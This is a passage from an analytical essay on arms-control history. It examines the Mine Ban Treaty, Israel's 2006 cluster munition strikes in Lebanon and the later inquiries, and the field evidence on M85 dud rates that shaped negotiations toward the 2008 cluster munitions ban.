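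Korea was probably the best case anywhere for a conditional safeguard. Two disciplined allied armies held a static line, with money to maintain the minefields and no villagers living among them. The conference refused an exception more because of what it would do to the treaty than because of the safety of those minefields. Most governments can describe their own border as exceptional. The conference also rejected another state's request to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", on the ground that any such exception would undermine the whole ban.

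Fairness also mattered. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to prevent a two-thirds majority for the American requests, and some were among the world's most heavily mined countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* quoted analysts who thought the drafters were reluctant to exempt an expensive weapon made mainly by the United States while forbidding poor countries the cheap mines they could make themselves. Delegates also told Velin that weakening the text would be pointless, since China and Russia would still stay out.

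The ban's supporters had given up the participation of many of the main producers and users to get a rule without exceptions. The Arms Control Association reported that more than half of the 61 members of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, had not committed to signing. According to American officials, those countries accounted for at least half of the past activity involving anti-personnel mines.

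### What the treaty forbids and allows

More than 120 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Members may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help anyone else do so. Goldblat (1999), in *Anti-Personnel Mines*, describes the treaty as the first international ban on possessing a conventional weapon that was already widely used.

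Under the treaty, an anti-personnel mine is one designed to go off when someone touches it, comes near it or is simply there, and able to injure or kill people. Because the definition depends on how the device is set off, a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier fires it by remote control but illegal if a tripwire sets it off. The definition also covers improvised bombs that work as anti-personnel mines.

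| Device | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived anti-personnel mine | Lawful in a marked, monitored and protected area | Banned |
| Self-destructing anti-personnel mine | Lawful without a fence | Banned |
| Anti-personnel mine that metal detectors cannot find | Banned, with a delay of up to nine years for older mines | Banned |
| Claymore with a tripwire | Lawful under conditions | Banned |
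| Claymore that a soldier fires | Lawful with general precautions | Lawful |
| Anti-vehicle mine, with or without an anti-handling device | Lawful under conditions | Lawful |

The rule on anti-vehicle mines left a difficulty because some anti-handling devices are so sensitive that an innocent touch might set them off. Several states said in Oslo that a mine with such a device would count as an anti-personnel mine, and the final wording refers to attempts to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Australia had proposed an exemption for mines that could harm only combatants. The other states rejected it, partly because they did not believe anyone made or was developing such a mine.

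Members may keep some anti-personnel mines for training people to detect and clear them, but no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Campaigners wanted a fixed limit but did not get one. Several governments said they understood the phrase to mean one or two thousand mines.

Each member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its mined land, and it can ask the other members for more time for clearance. Austria's first draft had allowed one year for destruction and five for clearance, which many governments thought unrealistic. Until the land is clear, the member must mark, monitor and fence it to at least the standard of Amended Protocol II, so the treaty still depends on fences, but only for mines already in the ground.

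The treaty's checks on compliance are modest. Members report every year on their stockpiles, mined areas and training mines. If one member doubts another's conduct, it can ask for an explanation, and a majority of members can send a fact-finding mission. But outsiders can detect a breach more easily than under Amended Protocol II, because a newly laid anti-personnel mine is sufficient evidence.

A member can withdraw with six months' notice, and several European members have done so. If a member is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

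### How much broken rules mattered

Past violations of the rules were part of the case for a ban. According to United Nations records, a speaker at an earlier session of the review conference said the ICRC's study of past wars showed how hard it was to use mines lawfully and how little they achieved. New Zealand reached the same conclusion at the closing meeting and asked for a total ban.

But Pakistan gave an even blunter account of the violations and never joined the treaty. It concluded that the world should respond more firmly to violations of the law, and it kept its own mines for defence. A government could accept that armies had broken the rules and still believe that its own army would follow them. The speeches are also at least as much about what the new Protocol allowed, such as the nine-year delay, as about whether anyone would obey it. When states signed the ban, nobody had tested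 the amended conditions, which entered into force a year later.

Much of the worst mine use did not violate the 1980 Protocol, which had few members and did not cover civil wars. This weakens the claim that states had tried conditional rules and seen them fail. A supporter of Amended Protocol II could argue that the right response to narrow rules with few members was to widen them, as the review conference did.

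Maslen and Herby attribute the success of the Oslo negotiations mainly to political will, media attention after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Selebi's chairmanship. They also report that Austria's first draft said states were banning mines because the weapons were excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Some governments that were willing to give up mines objected that this wording implied they had been breaking international law all along, and Austria removed it. The final preamble does refer to the general principle that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, which the United States and Britain had resisted.

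Scholars have mostly emphasised the campaign. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argues that campaigners working across borders taught governments to see their own security interests differently. Maresca and Maslen, in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*, write that the ICRC had never campaigned so widely against a weapon, and that media companies gave it advertising space worth over $3 million. The ICRC tried to stigmatise mines through its advertisements and by arranging visits for journalists to meet people the mines had injured. Its message was about harm, so it worked whether or not the soldiers responsible had broken a rule.

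In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower follows American policy over 25 years and finds something similar. Campaigners and American politicians repeatedly drew officials into arguments about the humanitarian harm of mines, and successive governments gradually made concessions to blunt the criticism. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost the entire ban, although the United States did not join the treaty.

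A ban was feasible because anti-personnel mines had low military value. Human Rights Watch (1997) searched American military archives and concluded that the mines were not essential even in Korea. The Pentagon disagreed, as did governments that did not join the ban, such as India, China and Russia. On the whole, the states that gave up mines expected to lose less by doing so than the states that kept them.

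The choice of forum probably mattered most to the timing. The Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, took up mines in 1997 and made no progress, according to SIPRI's *The ban on anti-personnel mines*. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, list the possibility of a two-thirds vote as an advantage of leaving the CCW. But a different voting rule could not have produced a ban unless some governments already wanted one, and more than 40 did by May 1996.

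On this evidence, non-compliance was a secondary reason for the ban. It made promises of better behaviour hard to believe, especially without verification. The main motives were the injuries to civilians and the campaign about them, and most of the governments concerned could do without the weapon.

### What followed, up to 2021

By 2021 the treaty had 164 members. They had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). The destruction of these mines is the clearest result of the ban, because the treaty required it and members reported on it each year.

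Stockpiles outside the treaty are much harder to measure. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) gives a late-1990s estimate that the world's arsenals held 100 to 200 million mines. Campaigners attributed about 110 million of these to China, but a Chinese official said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed a great many, or the original estimate may have been badly wrong. Some non-members certainly reduced their stocks. The United States had planned to destroy about three million long-lived mines by the end of 1999, under a policy that Clinton announced before the Ottawa process began.

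Governments that joined the treaty almost entirely stopped laying mines. By 2021 Landmine Monitor had confirmed only one case of use by a member's forces, in Yemen in 2011. Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq all fought long wars as members, and the Monitor confirmed no use by their governments, although armed groups in all three laid improvised mines. The low number of cases is therefore probably not only because peaceful countries were the ones that joined. Signing alone was less effective than joining. Angola appealed for a ban in 1996 and signed the treaty in 1997, but its army kept laying mines until the civil war ended in 2002, the year Angola became a full member.

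Non-members laid many more mines. India and Pakistan mined their border in 2001 and 2002, and Russia, Syria and Myanmar also used mines after the treaty entered into force. Even so, use by governments became rare. In its 2021 report, which covered a little over a year, the Monitor confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's.

Production and trade declined too. More than 50 countries had once made anti-personnel mines, and by 2021 the Monitor listed 12 that still did so or had not given up the right. It found no open trade between governments. The ban does not fully explain the decline in trade, because Ukraine told the 1996 conference that it and 46 other countries were already observing moratoria on exports.

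Casualties matter most, but the evidence on them is weaker. Human Rights Watch credits the treaty with a significant fall in the number of new victims each year. In the mid-1990s Clinton and the UN used estimates of about 25,000 victims a year. Landmine Monitor counted just over 9,000 in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and 7,073 in 2020. Comparing the 25,000 estimate with the 2020 count would exaggerate the improvement, because the estimate covered all casualties and the Monitor counts only those it can record. The Monitor's figures fell by more than 60 per cent between 1999 and 2013, then doubled by 2020, when they were about a quarter below the 1999 total.

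These counts also include people killed or injured by anti-vehicle mines and other leftover explosives, so they do not show the casualties from anti-personnel mines alone. Better reporting over the years may have hidden part of the decline.

Several other developments could explain much of the fall. Wars ended in Angola, Cambodia and Sri Lanka, so mine-laying stopped and clearance teams could work. The increase after 2013 came largely from fighting in countries such as Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, where armed groups made their own mines in large numbers. Casualties seem to follow the course of wars at least as closely as they follow the growth in the treaty's membership.

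Clearance and safety education also began before the ban, and non-members paid for some of it. In the speech explaining why he would not sign, Clinton said that mine deaths had already halved in the parts of Cambodia where American experts worked, and casualties in Namibia had fallen by 90 per cent. The treaty set clearance deadlines and encouraged donors to fund the work, so some of the later progress is due to the ban. But governments could have funded the same clearance under Amended Protocol II. The ban's distinctive contribution was to destroy stockpiles and stop member governments from laying new mines, and nobody can say with confidence how many casualties that prevented.

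## Israel's orders on cluster munitions in Lebanon, 2006

No treaty banned cluster munitions in 2006. An army could lawfully fire them if it followed the general law of war, which forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians or that harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Israel was under stricter limits when it fought Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement and political party, for 34 days that July and August. Its chief of staff had reportedly restricted where the army could use cluster munitions, and the United States, which had supplied many of them, had set conditions on their use.

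### The army's rule and the American conditions

Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the chief of staff, had set regulations that allowed cluster munitions only in open, unpopulated areas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'N. Command ordered cluster bombing'*. Other press accounts describe the rule differently. Greenberg, in *IDF*, reported that officials said there was no formal order against using the weapon, but units needed a series of authorisations. An artillery officer told Ynet, an Israeli news site, that soldiers had to keep their fire 400 to 600 metres from buildings, and that the distance kept changing for no reason.

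Israel had written limits of some kind on the use of cluster munitions. The government appointed the Winograd Commission, under Judge Eliyahu Winograd, to examine the conduct of the war, and its members read the operational plans. The commission's *The Conduct of Israel in Light of International Law* (2008) records that the plans had a detailed appendix on international law, with special guidelines for cluster bombs.

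The United States first exported cluster munitions to Israel in 1976 and made a separate agreement on their use, which it reaffirmed in April 1978 after Israeli strikes caused civilian casualties in Lebanon. The agreements are secret, but Human Rights Watch's *Israel's Statements on the Use of Cluster Munitions* summarises reports of their terms. According to these reports, Israel could use the weapons only against organised Arab armies, in a war like those of 1967 and 1973, and only against clearly defined military targets. It could not use them where civilians were known to be present or normally lived.

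If these reports are accurate, the American conditions were much stricter than Halutz's rule. They would have barred firing the shells anywhere in this war, because Hezbollah was not a state's army. They would also have barred firing on a village whose residents had fled, because civilians normally lived there.

### What Israel fired, and where

The table lists the main types of cluster munition Israel used, with figures from Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. The last column gives the number of duds clearance teams had destroyed by January 2008.

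| Munition | Submunitions in each | Made in | Duds destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M26 rocket | 644 | United States | 57,271 |
| M483A1 artillery shell | 88 | United States | 46,082 |
| CBU-58B aircraft bomb | 650 | United States | 28,136 |
| M395 and M396 artillery shells | 63 or 49 | Israel | 6,892 |

American submunitions made up 95 per cent of these duds. They probably made up a smaller share of what Israel fired, because some were very old and failed more often. Human Rights Watch's researchers saw bomb casings with a loading date of September 1973, one of which had carried a one-year warranty.

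The UN's mine action centre in southern Lebanon made a rough estimate that Israel had fired between 2.6 and 4 million submunitions. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon*, the centre took a press report of 160,000 artillery shells, assumed that 10 to 20 per cent were cluster shells, and added 1,800 rockets that soldiers had mentioned to the newspaper Haaretz. Other soldiers told Human Rights Watch about another 1,000 rockets, which would raise the range to between 3.2 and 4.6 million. Even the UN's lowest figure is well above the 1.9 million submunitions that the American-led coalition used in Iraq in 2003.

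The timing of the strikes caused much of the outrage. The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire on 11 August, and it took effect on the morning of 14 August. According to the UN, Israel fired 90 per cent of the cluster munitions it used in the war in those last 72 hours. Chris Clark, who ran the mine action centre, based this figure largely on what he had seen himself and on how few reports of cluster strikes had come in earlier.

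Reservists in a rocket unit, however, told Human Rights Watch that most rocket attacks came before the last three days, and that their unit later ran short of ammunition. If they were right, fewer than 90 per cent of the submunitions were fired in the last three days, because half of the 1,800 rockets would have carried about 15 per cent of the UN's highest total. But firing clearly surged at the end. UN observers recorded about 6,000 fire missions of all kinds a day in the last three days, three times the average for the war, and village officials described a great increase in cluster strikes.

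By January 2008 the UN had identified 962 strike sites across 1,400 square kilometres. Israel said it had aimed most of its fire at open ground, while Clark said the vast majority had hit towns. The evidence partly supports each claim. Of the 38.7 square kilometres that deminers had confirmed as contaminated, only 4.3, or 11 per cent, were urban. But Landmine Action, a non-governmental organisation, calculated from UN maps that 60 per cent of the strikes were centred less than 500 metres from a built-up area. Villagers farmed the land around their houses, so strikes on orchards could endanger them too.

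The strikes themselves seem to have killed few civilians, because most residents had left or were in shelters. People went home as soon as the ceasefire began and found duds in houses, gardens and trees. At the hospital in Tebnine, hundreds of duds at the entrance trapped doctors and patients inside. Human Rights Watch reports that by 15 January 2008 the UN had counted 192 civilian casualties from duds since the ceasefire, including 20 deaths, and 29 casualties among deminers. Israel Hayom (2024) later reported more than 40 civilians killed and about 300 injured.

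Clark put the average dud rate at 25 per cent. An Israeli army lawyer, Major Dorit Tuval, said it was under 10 per cent as far as she knew. Even a 10 per cent rate would mean 260,000 duds, based on the UN's lowest estimate of how many submunitions Israel fired. Israel's newest submunitions, which had self-destruct fuses, also failed far more often than they had in tests.

The army gave UN peacekeepers maps of its targets after the war. The maps were apparently not enough, since Amnesty International was still asking Israel in early 2008 to give the UN the coordinates of its strikes.

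### How the limits gave way

The army's limits were hard to keep with the M26 rocket. It is unguided and can land up to 1,200 metres from its target, according to *IDF admits targeting civilian areas in Lebanon with cluster bombs* (Hasson and Rapoport, 2006). A safety distance of 400 or 600 metres could not reliably protect a village from it. Batteries typically fired six rockets at a time, scattering 3,864 submunitions over a one-kilometre radius. One commander told Haaretz that his unit had orders to "flood" an area to make up for the rockets' inaccuracy.

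The army also had new guided rockets. In theory, half would land within 50 metres of the target, but soldiers told Human Rights Watch that the army fired only 130 of them, all early in the war.

The speed of Israel's return fire also left little time to check for civilians near the launch site. Israeli radar tracked each Hezbollah rocket in flight, and a battery usually fired back within 60 to 90 seconds of receiving the coordinates, hoping to hit the launch crew before it escaped.

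Soldiers and commanders disagreed about who had authorised the fire. Military sources told The Jerusalem Post that Northern Command, under Major General Udi Adam, had ordered artillery units to fire cluster munitions into populated areas in the last days of the war, despite Halutz's order. Senior sources in the command did not deny this. Artillery officers told Ynet they had followed orders and that a representative of the land forces command had approved their fire.

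A rocket battery commander told Hasson and Rapoport that his men had fired many rockets at "General Staff targets" north of the Litani river, meaning that Halutz's office had approved both the targets and the type of munition. UN teams later found cluster strike sites in populated areas north of the river. If the commander was right, Halutz's office may have approved some of the strikes that violated its own order.

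Halutz told reporters that he believed his orders had been explicit. Most of the other accounts come from anonymous soldiers, who had an interest in blaming someone else.

It is also unclear how much the civilian government knew. Defence minister Amir Peretz's office said he learned during the fighting that the army was using cluster munitions, asked for an explanation, and was told the army was keeping to international agreements. His former adviser Hagai Alon later said the army had used them for two weeks without informing the government, the Associated Press reported. The army denied this.

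### Six inquiries

Six official inquiries examined the strikes within 18 months of the war.

| Date | Inquiry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Four UN human rights experts | The strikes were inconsistent with the principles of distinction and proportionality |
| November 2006 | Israeli army, first inquiry | Units had not always followed Halutz's orders, but had aimed only at legitimate military targets |
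| November 2006 | UN Commission of Inquiry | The strikes were indiscriminate and excessive, with no military necessity |
| January 2007 | US State Department | Israel "may have" violated its agreements |
| December 2007 | Israeli Military Advocate General | There were deviations from orders but no breach of international law, and nobody would face charges |
| January 2008 | Winograd Commission | Rules were unclear and discipline was poor, but there was no deliberate breach of international law |

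The first army inquiry, under Brigadier General Michel Ben-Baruch, led Halutz to order a fuller one under Major General Gershon HaCohen. The Military Advocate General, Brigadier General Avihai Mandelblit, then reviewed the findings. He accepted that soldiers had fired into residential areas against orders, but considered this lawful because it was "a concrete military necessity" to stop the rockets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli military finds cluster bomb use in Lebanon war was legal*. Loewenstein's *War crimes aren't war crimes when carried out by principled Zionists* quotes a news report that Mandelblit also ruled out disciplinary action, partly because some of those involved, including Adam, had retired.

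Mandelblit's position is coherent, because an army can give its soldiers stricter orders than the law requires. But an order that officers can break without penalty protects civilians only if the officers choose to follow it.

The Winograd Commission was harder on the army's organisation. Izenberg and Paul, in *Army urged to review inadequate cluster bomb rules*, quote its finding that the rules had remained unclear and that commanders had neither noticed nor prevented the breaches during the war. The rules also did not cover the common case of a village whose residents had fled and from which Hezbollah was firing rockets. An officer could have thought such a village was unpopulated and therefore open to attack. The commission recommended that the army clarify and enforce its rules, and that an outside body take part in investigations of the war.

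The two UN inquiries differed on Israel's motives. Alston, Hunt and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Mission to Lebanon and Israel* that carrying out most of the strikes in the last 72 hours would, "if proven", indicate an intention to stop civilians from returning. The Commission of Inquiry concluded outright that Israel had deliberately made farmland unusable. Human Rights Watch, itself a severe critic of the strikes, pointed out that the commission did not explicitly cite its evidence for this.

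According to The Jerusalem Post's *Cluster bomb use deemed war crime by UN team*, the commission's mandate covered only Israeli violations, and Israel's ambassador to the UN objected that its report ignored Hezbollah's attacks. Hezbollah had also fired cluster munitions at Israel.

The army did not publish the evidence from either of its inquiries, so nobody outside it can say how many strikes broke the order or calculate a compliance rate.

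### Israel's defence

Israel argued that Hezbollah was firing rockets at Israeli towns from villages and thick vegetation, and that only cluster munitions let it respond immediately and cover the whole launching area. Lieutenant Colonel David Benjamin, an army lawyer, told Human Rights Watch that soldiers used more accurate weapons when they knew exactly where a launcher was, but that they often didn't know. The army said that it had repeatedly warned residents to leave, and that it had fired on villages only in response to rockets from there and only when it believed the villages were almost empty. Tuval said the army had limited its use of cluster munitions near built-up areas, even though this put it at some military disadvantage.

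The Winograd Commission found that Hezbollah had aimed many rockets at towns and had hidden some weapons in homes and places of worship. On the last day of the war, Hezbollah launched 252 rockets, its highest daily total. These attacks help explain Israel's urgency, but the last day's total suggests that the cluster strikes had not stopped the launches. Israel said the strikes had disrupted the attacks, but gave no information showing significant damage to Hezbollah's fighters or weapons.

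The evidence about targets is weaker than either side's claims. Human Rights Watch visited more than 40 towns and villages and found clear signs of Hezbollah forces in only one. But most potential witnesses had fled or were indoors during the strikes, and the organisation acknowledged that its interviews could not prove there had been no targets. NGO Monitor's *Human Rights Watch's Cluster Munitions Report* accuses Human Rights Watch of bias, contrasting its 131-page report on Israel's cluster munitions with a one-page press release on Hezbollah's. Human Rights Watch had also covered Hezbollah's cluster attacks in a separate report on the group's rocket fire. Israel could have answered many of the doubts by naming the target of each strike, but it declined to do so.

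The warnings to civilians probably saved lives during the strikes, but Human Rights Watch's *Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions and International Humanitarian Law* describes residents who stayed because they were poor or ill, were looking after relatives, or thought the roads too dangerous.

A warning also doesn't protect people from duds when they return, and by 11 August they were probably going to return soon. Benjamin called the duds a "solvable" problem if civilians kept out until teams had cleared the land, but people were going home within hours of the ceasefire. Soldiers said they had been trained to expect 15 per cent of the M26's submunitions to fail. A reserve officer told a reporter that regulations forbade firing cluster munitions into areas the army planned to enter. The army therefore seems to have had a rule to protect its own soldiers from duds, while its rule for civilians,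 as reported, took no account of people who would return later.

### Enforcing the American conditions

In July 1982, the Reagan administration had suspended exports of cluster munitions to Israel after Israel fired them at civilian targets in Lebanon. It found that Israel had violated the understandings of 1976 and 1978. The administration quietly lifted the suspension six years later, in November 1988.

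In August 2006 the State Department opened another investigation into Israel's use of cluster munitions. Its officials doubted that sanctions would follow but thought an inquiry might ease criticism from Arab states, according to Ynet's *US probing Israel use of cluster bombs*. In January 2007 the department reported to Congress only that Israel "may have" broken the terms for using the weapons. Yet those terms reportedly ruled out areas where civilians normally lived, and the Israeli army had admitted two months earlier that it had fired on built-up areas.

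A supplier has little power over weapons it has already delivered. Soldiers estimated that Israel had about 18,000 M26 rockets before the war. After firing 2,800, it would still have had more than 15,000, which a halt to exports would not have affected. The bombs loaded in 1973 were still in Israel's stockpile 33 years later, long after the earlier suspension had ended.

Secrecy weakened the conditions further. Lebanese civilians and foreign journalists could see where the submunitions had landed, but could not check this against the text of the agreements. Only the Israeli and US governments could, and the United States, which was responsible for enforcement, was Israel's ally. The 1982 suspension was still a heavier penalty than anything the CCW provided for at the time, and it shows that a willing supplier can punish a breach. But it did not undo the harm or prevent a much larger use of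 the same weapons in 2006.

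## Dud-rate limits and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions

Some of the artillery shells that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006 scattered M85 submunitions, which have a second fuse meant to destroy any that fail to explode on landing. Several governments that owned M85s or similar weapons wanted to keep them legal because of this safeguard. If the fuse worked, few duds would remain even when commanders broke the rules about where to fire, as some Israeli commanders had.

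### The proposed condition

Governments proposed two main versions of the condition. Britain circulated a draft treaty that would have banned only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism, such as a self-destruct fuse. Other states preferred a maximum dud rate, usually 1 per cent, and some wanted to require both.

According to Human Rights Watch's *The Path to an Absolute Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2010), the US defence secretary, William Cohen, had already set a 1 per cent dud-rate limit in January 2001 for any submunition reaching a production decision in fiscal year 2005 or later. His policy did not affect weapons already in stock.

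The condition appealed to states with newer weapons because they would have had to give up little. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that almost all the governments negotiating in 2007 seemed willing to give up older cluster munitions. At least 22 countries held artillery submunitions with self-destruct fuses, which they could have kept using. Norway, for example, had 53,000 cluster shells, which made up 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition.

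There was also a respectable humanitarian argument for limiting dud rates. Clearance teams had reported dud rates of 10 to 30 per cent, and sometimes more, among older submunitions, so an actual rate of 1 per cent would remove at least nine-tenths of the duds. Soldiers advancing over the same ground would also be safer.

Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, who edited the M85 study, suspected that makers and armies chose the 1 per cent figure because it was the lowest rate they could reasonably achieve in tests. Nobody seems to have derived it from the number of casualties it would prevent.

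### Counting M85 duds in Lebanon

The M85 was the obvious test case because governments widely regarded it as the most reliable submunition of its kind. Many of its owners claimed a dud rate below 1 per cent, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent.

The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and duds. She had a stake in the result because she was a leader of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign for a ban, but the team published its method and photographed the duds it found.

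Israel had not released the number of shells it fired at each place, so the team worked this out from the debris. Each of these shells held 49 M85s. When a shell opens, it drops its base and a metal plate, and the empty casing flies on and often leaves a crater. The team used these remains to count the shells, multiplied that number by 49 and compared the result with the number of duds. Clearance staff searched the surface, then used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, and continued for 50 metres beyond the last dud. They also counted duds that Lebanese soldiers had already destroyed if they could establish where the duds had been.

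Clearance organisations had reported 107 sites with either M85s or a nearly identical submunition that had no self-destruct fuse. The team confirmed that 19 of them were M85 sites and studied six in detail. Three had good enough evidence to calculate a dud rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
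| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, the team counted 42 duds among 392 submunitions. A dud rate of 1 per cent would have produced about four. One of the 19 at the first site had already exploded and killed a goat.

These rates exclude shells that crashed unopened or opened too close to the ground, because the team wanted to measure the reliability of the submunition itself. At the third site, three such shells left another 43 duds. Including those shells would raise the site's dud rate to 25 per cent, which is closer to what the landowner faced.

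The sample is biased in the other direction. The team learned of the sites because somebody had found duds there, so a strike that left none would not have been on the list. But this can hardly explain the whole gap. For the true rate to be 1 per cent, the 42 duds would have to come from about 86 shells, so about 78 shells beyond those in the sample would have had to leave no duds.

The 10 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable average for the whole war, and King and colleagues did not present it as one. Another clearance organisation estimated a dud rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different M85 site, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* quotes an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent from Norway's defence research establishment.

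Conditions in Lebanon had also favoured a low dud rate. The ground was mostly hard, the M85s dated from 1990 and had been stored well, and the gun crews were professionals who were not under artillery fire. The dud rate would probably be higher in mud or thick vegetation, with older ammunition.

### Why the second fuse failed

The shell opens about 500 metres up and throws out its submunitions while they are still spinning. The spin releases a locking pin in each one. A ribbon unfurls, and its drag unscrews the firing pin. This frees a small slide to move the detonator into place beneath the firing pin. The slide's movement arms the submunition and lights a slow-burning delay. On landing, the firing pin should hit the detonator. If this does not set off the charge, the delay should set off the same detonator a few seconds later.

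The second fuse is only a partial back-up, because it cannot work unless the submunition has armed, and a faulty detonator makes both fuses fail. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before either fuse was ready to work.

Many of the duds examined had visible damage. The submunitions are stacked inside the shell, with each fuse fitting into the base of the next. As they fly apart, one can crush the slot that another's slide moves in. Some collide in the air or tear off each other's ribbons. Others explode early and hit their neighbours with fragments. A more powerful propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which increases the strain on the parts.

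In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both of their fuses had failed. In some, the delay had burned without setting off the main charge. Such delays are sensitive to age and have to survive the shock of firing.

### Why the tests looked better

Norway tested its own M85s in 2006 on a flat range covered with sand and gravel. Of 9,408 submunitions, 104 became duds, a rate of 1.11 per cent. But the hard surface set off nearly all the submunitions on impact, so the safeguard, a self-destruct fuse, was tested only 35 times. It destroyed 26 submunitions, a success rate of 74 per cent, and failed in nine others that had armed. Without the fuse, the overall dud rate would have been 1.38 per cent.

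These figures allow a rough estimate of what might happen on softer ground. The dud rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *f* × (1 − *s*)

where *u* is the share of submunitions that never arm, *f* is the share of armed ones that do not explode on impact, and *s* is the share of those that the self-destruct fuse then destroys. In the Norwegian test, *u* was about 1 per cent, *f* was 0.4 per cent and *s* was 74 per cent. If mud or vegetation raised *f* to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the dud rate would be about 6 per cent. The same weapon could pass a 1 per cent limit on gravel and fail it badly in a field.

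The average also combined firings with different dud rates. The rate was 1.47 per cent with the most powerful charge that Norway's guns could use. Longer-barrelled British, German, Swiss and Israeli guns could use an even stronger charge. Earlier tests had produced higher rates of 2.04 per cent for Norwegian M85s and 2.3 per cent for British ones. The British defence ministry combined its 2.3 per cent with a result of 0.74 per cent from acceptance tests and quoted an overall rate of 1.9 per cent.

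More realistic tests would be possible but hazardous. In *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations, Borrie (2009) reports that someone at a meeting of experts in Montreux in April 2007 asked Dullum why Norway did not test under battlefield conditions. Dullum replied that doing so regularly would give Norway a large problem with unexploded munitions.

### The dispute over "hazardous" duds

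Some makers and governments counted only the duds that had armed, calling them "hazardous" or "dangerous". The M85's maker, Israel Military Industries, claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06 per cent. In 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would have immediately stopped the use of submunitions with a dangerous dud rate of 1 per cent or more.

Counting only armed duds can greatly lower the reported dud rate. *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, by Norwegian People's Aid, gives the example of an army that tests 5,000 submunitions and finds 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The ordinary dud rate is 7 per cent, but the dangerous dud rate is 0.7 per cent, so the weapon would pass Germany's test.

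Those who favoured leaving out unarmed duds argued that they could not explode by accident. Norway's defence research establishment believed this and designed an experiment to confirm it. Researchers put 133 unarmed duds, one at a time, into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Thirty-two exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s. In separate tests on inert M85s, one light hammer blow could arm them.

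About three-quarters of the duds survived this treatment, so an unarmed dud may well be safer than an armed one. But, as with the failed mines in Kuwait, clearance teams still have to deal with both. If a tenth of the M85s used in Lebanon became duds and half of those were armed, the hazardous dud rate was about 5 per cent even by the maker's definition, more than 80 times the claimed figure.

### What a 1 per cent rate would leave

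If every submunition had met the 1 per cent limit, up to 40,000 duds could still have been left in Lebanon, based on the UN's highest estimate of about 4 million submunitions of all types. A single launcher firing its full load of 12 M26 rockets scatters 7,728 submunitions and would still leave about 77 duds. In the 1991 Gulf War, armies used some 20 million submunitions, which would have left 200,000 duds.

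Supporters of the limit could fairly reply that 40,000 duds would have been far better than what happened. At the 25 per cent dud rate that Chris Clark estimated, there would have been a million, so a true 1 per cent rate would have prevented 96 per cent of them. But the best weapon available had a dud rate far above 1 per cent wherever anyone had measured it.

Defenders of cluster munitions also pointed out that all explosive weapons produce duds. But cluster munitions leave far more of them, as *M85* (2007) explains in a notice that Norwegian People's Aid added when it reissued the study in 2025, after Lithuania had left the ban. If 10 per cent of single-warhead missiles failed, firing 500 would leave 50 duds. At the same rate, 500 missiles carrying 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500. According to the notice, no cluster munition developed since 2008 changes the study's main conclusions.

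### From Oslo to Dublin

At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, 25 states supported negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, but the conference rejected the idea. Norway then announced that it would start a separate process to negotiate one, as Canada had done for mines ten years earlier.

In February 2007, 49 governments met in Oslo, and 46 of them agreed in a declaration to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase was deliberately vague, so governments that wanted to ban every cluster munition could sign alongside those that hoped to keep their M85s.

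John Borrie followed the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, and Norway funded his book. He describes how the states with newer weapons lost their advantage over the following year. About 15 states, mostly American allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan, worked together to protect their interests. They expected the treaty to separate good cluster munitions from bad ones. A draft discussed in Lima in May 2007 referred to "prohibited" cluster munitions, which they took to mean that others would remain legal.

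Campaigners worried that dividing the weapons this way would let opponents demand proof that each type was harmful. They pressed the organising governments to define cluster munitions broadly, ban them all, and then consider exceptions. The draft for the next conference, in Vienna that December, took this approach. It banned any munition that released explosive submunitions and left three blank entries after the definition for possible exclusions. A state that wanted to keep a weapon now had to persuade the others to exclude it from the ban.

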